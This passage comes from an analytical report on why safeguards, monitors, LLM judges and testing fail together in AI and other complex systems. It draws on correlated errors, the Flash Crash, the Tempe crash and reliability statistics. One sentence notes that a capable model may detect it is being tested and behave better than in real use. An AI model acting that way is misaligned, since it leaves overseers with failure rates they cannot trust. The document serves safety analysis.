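Adding agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent chains, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. But accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, because later agents removed or spoiled some true statements.

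The score could have fallen partly because of which model answered last. GPT-5.3 appears to have written every first answer in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B every third, since each model's average score matches the average for that position to six decimal places. A separate comparison of different orders suggests that some of the correction was real. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it answered first.

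Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual false claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. About half of the false claims thus survived each step in some form, which gives an R of very roughly 0.5 when one agent reads each answer. If three agents built on each answer and treated its claims in the same way, R would be about 1.5. The same models could therefore reduce errors when arranged in a chain but multiply them in a more connected group.

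An extra agent helps if it removes more errors than it passes on. A reviewer lowers R if it can consult a reliable source and reject a faulty message. If it reads only what the other agents wrote, it may just repeat the mistake, and each repetition makes the apparent consensus stronger. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

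### From question answering to deployed systems

The numbers from these experiments probably won't carry over to deployed systems, because most of the tasks had a known answer and ended after a few exchanges. A deployed agent may work for days, save notes and change things in the world. The AI Village case shows why saved files matter. Newer messages soon bury a mistake in a chat, but a file remains until someone deletes it. In the spread model, saving an error to a file lowers δ, the chance that the group drops the error.

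Deployed systems can also be better protected than the experimental ones. In software work, a failed test exposes a mistake no matter how many agents agreed with it. Errors there tend to surface sooner than errors in legal advice or long-term planning, where often only an expert can judge the result. More capable models should catch more mistakes, but they don't remove the problem. The largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate before they added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when the shared input was wrong.

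The broader findings are more likely to hold up. Central agents, plausible wording and the power to block a message will probably still matter in a larger system. The strength of each effect will vary, as it did even within question answering, where REPA's ranking correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. Developers will have to measure whether errors grow in their own product. For a small workflow, Yu and colleagues got reasonably stable estimates from about 100 measurements per agent.

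### Overload and retries

A system can also fail when every message is correct but too many arrive. Software that gets no answer usually resends the request, which is sensible if failures are brief and random. If each attempt fails with probability p and the software keeps trying, a request takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is the branching formula with p in place of R. That means two attempts when half of them fail and ten when 90% fail. But the extra attempts also raise p, because they add to the load and a heavier load makes more attempts fail.

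Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. The programs that use it wait two seconds for an answer, then resend the request, up to three more times. If the service stalls for five seconds, at least 400 requests are waiting when it resumes, so a new one will wait at least four seconds. Every program now times out before its answer arrives and resends its request, until the load has risen from 80 requests a second to 320.

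If the service handles requests in order and does not discard abandoned ones, it spends all its time on answers that no program is waiting for. The queue keeps growing, although real demand never exceeded 80 requests a second. The original fault lasted five seconds, but the failure continues until someone clears the queue or stops the retries. In the San Francisco blackout, stopped taxis similarly added to the congestion that was causing requests for help.

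Retries also multiply when one program runs on top of another. An agent might attempt a step up to four times, the tool it uses might make up to four calls per attempt, and the network software might send each call up to four times. One step can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. An engineer who inspects only one of these programs will see a limit of four, not the possible total of 64. A single retry limit for the whole system would prevent the multiplication. Longer, randomly varied pauses between attempts also help, because they keep thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment.

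### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, trading programs from different firms formed a feedback loop. The Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint reconstruction of the crash that September, available through the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*.

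Markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Linking sales to volume normally makes sense, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon resold what they bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Much of the volume now came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, but the investor's program still responded to that volume by selling faster.

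The branching model gives a rough idea of when such a loop starts to grow. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to trade ten more among themselves. Each sale then adds 11 contracts to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × 11 = 0.99 contracts in response. If each sale leads to 11 further trades instead of ten, the program sells 1.08 contracts in response, so its selling grows with each round. Whether the 9% rule was safe therefore depended on how often other firms' programs resold what they bought, which the investor did not control.

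Buyers then became scarce, first for the E-Mini and later for individual shares. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee later noted that competition between exchanges had all but eliminated the rules that once required some traders to keep buying and selling. It also warned that the orders waiting in an electronic market can disappear quickly even on less unusual days.

In a survey that June, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers attributed the day's volatility mainly to overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded just as they had on the previous three days. This shows that their usual trading was not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it could still have been necessary for this one, in combination with conditions that were absent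 on the earlier days.

The fall in the E-Mini ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. The investor kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The investor's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day.

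## Why safeguards fail together

Designers usually try to stop errors by putting several safeguards in their path, such as a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the case for it rests on multiplication. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangers and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

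*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layered safeguards without saying how much each layer reduces risk. It adds that the product of the layers' failure probabilities must be corrected wherever the layers don't fail independently. This correction can be very large.

### Layers with a shared weakness

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the holes are placed at random, they rarely line up across several slices. A common-cause failure is like a hole in the same place in every slice.

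Reliability engineers estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, takes from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. In the simplest version, a fraction β of each safeguard's misses comes from a cause that defeats all the safeguards at once, and the other misses are independent. For n safeguards that each miss a share p of dangers,

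combined miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each of three safeguards misses 1% of dangers, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that all three share, then all three will miss the same danger with probability 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one time in 1,000.

| Safeguards | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
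| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second safeguard helps a lot, but later ones hardly help at all, because the term βp doesn't depend on the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With a β of only 0.1, all ten fail together once in 100 cases, so they do no better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

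Safeguards can also fail together even when they share no parts, because some dangers are hard to recognise. Suppose that a tenth of dangers are hard, and that each safeguard misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each safeguard then misses 1% of all dangers. Three together miss 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who used only hard cases would get through once in 1,000 attempts. Measuring each safeguard separately would not reveal this.

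There is some evidence that AI defences fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The defences' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all of these associations disappeared once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each attack. The test covered one model and single-message attacks, so it provides little evidence about agents.

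Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems safe in the first place. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, but their analysis was theoretical and gives no value for β.

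### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. A system built this way runs every version and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first rigorous test of that assumption.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran a million more tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently.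 On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version of the program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved versions from both universities. Later researchers attributed it to some inputs being hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program, and that it meant voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless.

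In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by five agent systems running various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

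Much of that gain came from outvoting a single very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting worked much less well against a mistake that many of the agents made, which was to use the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. About a third of the groups still failed on some tests. They averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that in nearly all of them a majority had the same fault.

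Using different models reduces the overlap in failures but does not remove it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested code from 12 models on 224 problems and found that programs from different models failed in more varied ways, but still failed on the same tests far more often than they would by chance.

### One model checking another

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work. A mistake that both models make is especially dangerous, because the checker doesn't catch it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.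 More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. The researchers' score therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

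similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers scored how similar models' mistakes were, with zero meaning that the models erred independently. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, today's much stronger models may be worse at catching one another's errors than these studies suggest, though both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions.

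Models also tend to favor similar models when grading. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, models graded written answers without seeing the correct ones. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. Judges also underrate stronger models because they sometimes reject correct answers.

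A larger panel adds surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. The sample included many items on which people were divided, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.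 But Kohli found about the same number of independent votes on a separate test of which answer people prefer.

Human reviewers may be less likely than models to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The figures come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

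*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of safeguards don't determine how often all of them fail at once. On one mathematics benchmark, all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly, though the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 3%. A designer therefore has to count joint failures directly, which is difficult if they are rare.

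### Common errors and rare ones

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights. With one method of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

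These models made errors often, and the same correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when errors are rare. Suppose the correlation ρ between two models' errors is 0.3 and each model accepts 10% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim in 3.7% of cases, nearly four times the 1% that independence predicts. If each accepts only 0.1%, both are wrong in about 300 cases per million, compared with 1 per million under independence. The joint error rate is then close to ρ × p, where p is each model's error rate. This is the first term of the beta-factor model with ρ in place of β. Benchmarks can measure ρ for common mistakes, but nobody knows whether rare ones have the same correlation.

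Researchers can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check cannot catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

Different checkers can also share an input. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same table of status codes, which the developers had misread, so comparing the checks could not reveal a misread code. Someone found the errors only after thinking the results looked thin and checking the catalogue's own documentation. An AI monitor that relies on the agent's summary of a document has the same weakness, even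 if it runs on a different model from the agent.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with several safeguards. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why none of them prevented the collision.

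Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, a second-by-second account of the crash, the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

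With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, and otherwise relied on the human operator. *Blind Spot* reports that the car began to slow gradually and alerted the operator a second later, when almost no time remained. Uber's setup also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

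The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Nobody else was in the car to notice. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings.

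These safeguards were far from independent. Uber had disabled or limited both kinds of emergency braking and relied on the operator to make up for it, so one person's lapse left the car with almost no protection. A car that drives well for hours also makes its operator less dependable, because people tend to stop watching a machine that seldom needs intervention, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. Multiplying the software's failure rate by an alert operator's would therefore badly understate the risk of both failing.

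The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it traced Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision to an inadequate safety culture. That culture was arguably the common cause, because Uber had decided how the software braked, whether the Volvo's systems stayed on and how many people sat in the car. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back and kept the Volvo's systems available while its own software drove. It also told investigators that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

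### The dispute over inevitability

Researchers have argued for decades about whether better management can prevent such accidents. Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems would eventually have system accidents however well people ran them, and that extra safeguards could not solve this because they add more interacting parts. The political scientist Scott Sagan supported Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near accidents involving American nuclear weapons. Sagan later argued that redundancy can also make people careless, because each person assumes that someone else is watching.

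The argument against adding safeguards is stronger when the safeguards share causes of failure. In the table above, a fourth safeguard prevents less than one additional miss per million dangers. If it causes accidents more often than that, the system is safer without it.

Partly in response to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what these organisations have in common. They study every known failure and near miss, and treat a period without problems as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, keep a few people constantly aware of the whole operation,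 practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone halt the work.

Perrow argued that an organisation cannot be both centralised enough to act as one and decentralised enough for operators to respond quickly. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), the high-reliability researchers answered that a strong common culture allows both, because people who share the same goals can safely make their own decisions. Perrow's supporters could reply that a good safety record is weak evidence about accidents expected once in a century. For example, the near accidents Sagan described happened in an organisation that had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

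Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, tried to reconcile the two sides by taking time into account. The holes in the cheese move as equipment, staff and habits change. They will line up eventually, but if that takes longer than the system will be in use, the inevitability doesn't matter in practice. An organisation can be highly reliable for years while its staff gradually adopt shortcuts that work on ordinary days. The danger comes when an emergency suddenly requires close coordination that they no longer practise. This seems right, but it gives no way to tell how long a particular organisation has before the holes line up.

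Nancy Leveson, who had run the 1986 experiment with Knight, objected that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. In Tempe, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed off as intended, and making that deactivation more reliable would not have saved anyone. Leveson and colleagues also doubted that the high-reliability cases refute Perrow, because some of them, such as air traffic control, have a lot of deliberate slack. The criticism applies less to the high-reliability school's advice than to its name, because studying near misses and letting anyone stop work are ways to prevent harm even when every part meets its specification.

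*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's argument to AI. It argues that a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but describe only a component, so they cannot show that the system around it is safe. It also criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The beta-factor model partly answers this criticism by allowing for shared causes, but someone must estimate β, and the estimate will leave out any cause that nobody has thought of. Kroll and colleagues also disagree with fatalistic readings of Perrow, arguing that most disasters arise from hazards that people knew about but failed to act on. Uber fits that description, since it had the means to discover that its operators were distracted.

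Dietterich instead draws on the high-reliability school. He recommends building AI systems from diverse models so that no single model's error is critical, but the later evidence on correlated errors suggests this will help less than he hoped. He also recommends using AI only where the people around it can become a high-reliability organisation. In 15 deployments at public events, face recognition used by the South Wales police produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Staff at such events could check each alarm before acting, but an officer with a body camera who is confronting someone believed to be armed could not.

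AI developers may find this standard harder to meet than aircraft carrier crews did. Those crews repeat similar operations for years, so what they learn from a near miss stays useful. An AI company may replace the model, its instructions and its tools within months, and each change can alter which safeguards fail together.

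## Why random testing misses these failures

A team can test for dangerous combinations by running the whole system many times in situations picked at random from those that will arise in use, and counting the failures. This random testing requires no theory of what might go wrong, but it takes an enormous number of runs when failures are rare.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is

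(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean runs, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely, which by convention means less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, but cannot rule out a rate slightly lower than that.

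Random testing can miss failures that would do a great deal of harm in a widely used product. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that developers may evaluate a model on thousands of examples, while the released model may process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in 2,000 queries has a 22% chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests, but it would occur 500,000 times in a day of one billion queries.

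Combinations of conditions are even harder to catch. In the earlier example of 40 unusual conditions, a given combination of three appears once in a million runs on average. A tester needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about 7.6 million for a 95% chance of seeing all 99 harmful combinations of three. A given combination of five would appear once in ten billion runs on average.

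Random testing is much better at revealing that something is wrong than at finding the worst failure. The 99 triples together cause a failure about once in 10,000 runs, so 30,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. But each failure usually exposes only one triple. If 98 of them waste a user's time and the other deletes a customer's database, 30,000 runs have only a 3% chance of including the deletion.

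### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most often quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

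Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure per ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

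Developers also fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether these repairs could make up for the missing test time. They used an earlier experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They generously assumed that later repairs would keep reducing the rate by the same factor, in which case the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

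Random testing is more practical for systems that act rarely in use but run quickly in tests. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target would require only 16 days of testing. Flight control is very different, but some AI products come closer to this case because a developer can test thousands of copies at once. If 10,000 copies each finish a run every minute, 3 million runs take five hours, but 10 billion take almost two years.

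A person or program must also decide whether each run succeeded. Butler and Finelli point out that this often makes a test much slower than normal operation. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, three million runs of the 40-condition system would produce 3,000 false alarms and about 300 real failures. Only about three of the real failures would come from any given triple.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other side and asked what a clean record promises about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, they derive

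probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failing. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who wants to be 95% sure can look ahead only about 53 hours.

Prior knowledge improves the forecast, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on that knowledge and very little on the test. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior confidence in a design is treated as failure-free hours already run. Suppose an observer would bet at even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure. After watching it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the observer would bet at even odds on the next 1,001,000 hours. A system can also fail after an impressive record. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell system's telephone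 switches in the United States reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to autonomous cars, using the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This matches the 3/n bound, since human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

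At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
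| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three is a small count, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to cause nine such crashes on average, which is still less than a sixth of the human figure, three or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time.

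*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large reduction in crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied by city. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more of these crashes than human drivers, though the sample there was small. The researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. *Rise of the machines* calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

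The data therefore settle the question for injuries, and for serious injuries and deaths combined, at least on the city streets where these cars operate. Settling it for injuries took far fewer than 271 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that had found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, which fits Kalra and Paddock's estimate that a few million would be enough.

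Only the comparison of deaths remains unsettled, as Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test them separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum assumes a fleet with no deaths. It is also based on a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles, which is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing rates per mile is valid only if the geography and operating conditions also match.

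Mileage is even less informative about failures that affect many cars at once. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in the San Francisco blackout, but the whole evening was only one independent test of its remote assistance. If ten large blackouts passed without a traffic jam, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a jam in the next one would still be 26%. Crash statistics also leave out a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

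### Faults that appear only once

How much a team gains by fixing the failures it finds depends on how the risk is spread across faults. The table compares three invented systems that each fail 100 times per million runs. For each system, a team runs a million tests, then fixes every fault that caused a failure.

| Faults in the system | How often each causes a failure | Faults found and fixed | Failures per million runs afterwards |
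| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 in a million runs | 10 | Almost none |
| 100 | 1 in a million runs | 63 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million runs | About 100 | 99 |

All three teams see about 100 failures. The first team traces them to ten faults and removes nearly all the risk. The third team makes ten times as many repairs but removes only 1% of the risk. Almost every failure it sees has a different cause, and its next million tests would produce about as many failures. The 40-condition system, with its 99 harmful triples, is close to the middle row.

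Koopman has made this argument about driverless cars, using the term "heavy tail". Roads can produce so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the total risk, even though a test fleet encounters most of them once or never. So fixing the ones it has encountered hardly changes the chance of encountering a new one.

There is good evidence that conventional software can contain many faults that each cause errors very rarely. The classic data come from *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, which Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. No realistic test would find a given fault of this kind, but in a product with 10,000 installations running all the time, it would appear about twice a year.

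In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, repairs achieved less once the frequent faults were gone. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Suppose a developer removes a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, but the repair has a 1% chance of adding one that causes a failure once a year. On average, the repair prevents 0.0002 failures a year and adds 0.01, which is 50 times as many. The repair could still be worthwhile if the old fault might kill someone and the new one would only be a nuisance.

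### When tests are not samples of use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this requires testers to know how people will actually use the system, draw cases at random from that pattern, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Trying the system haphazardly does not produce a fair sample.

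Test inputs often differ from those in real use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it receives after release. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more mistakes at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. A similar mismatch between tests and use affects combinations of conditions more than single conditions. If three independent conditions each occur in 1% of test runs but 3% of real ones, all three occur together 27 times as often in use as in testing.

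Tests also tend to be shorter than real sessions. Repeating a test that ends within minutes will never trigger a fault like Claude Code's caching bug, which needed a long idle period. Each repetition would lower the 3/n bound, but only for short sessions.

Testing in simplified surroundings leaves a similar gap. Developers often simulate rare and dangerous scenarios because real data are hard to collect, and the National Academies report warns that models trained this way may perform differently in the real world. To reveal interaction failures, a simulation must also reproduce how the components interact. If a simulated remote assistant always answers immediately, simulated taxis can cross any number of dark traffic signals without a queue of requests forming. Samples of past conditions also can't include new kinds of vehicles, objects and diseases.

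The software may change before enough evidence accumulates. Suppose a team updates an agent every week, after 100,000 clean runs of each version. If the agent had stayed the same all year, its 5.2 million clean runs would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1.7 million. For the latest version alone, the bound is one in 33,000, unless the team can show that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour. Waymo's crash comparison pools its software releases because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. It therefore describes the fleet's overall record, and Waymo evaluates each new release separately.

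A developer's good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has met its reliability target ten times out of ten, another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives the next product a one-in-12 chance of missing it, for an observer with no other information. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

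A capable model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which would make the measured failure rate too low even if the tasks were perfectly realistic.

### The case for sampling

Random testing still has advantages over more targeted methods. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the estimated failure rate is unbiased, because each failure occurs as often in the tests, on average, as it does in use. Random testing also does not require anyone to guess the cause in advance, so it has at least some chance of finding failures from combinations that engineers did not think to test.

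Random testing can measure the rate of common failures quickly. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate within 20%, whatever that rate is. A system that fails on 1% of runs produces that many in about 9,600 runs, which may take an afternoon. At one failure in a million runs, the same precision takes about 96 million runs.

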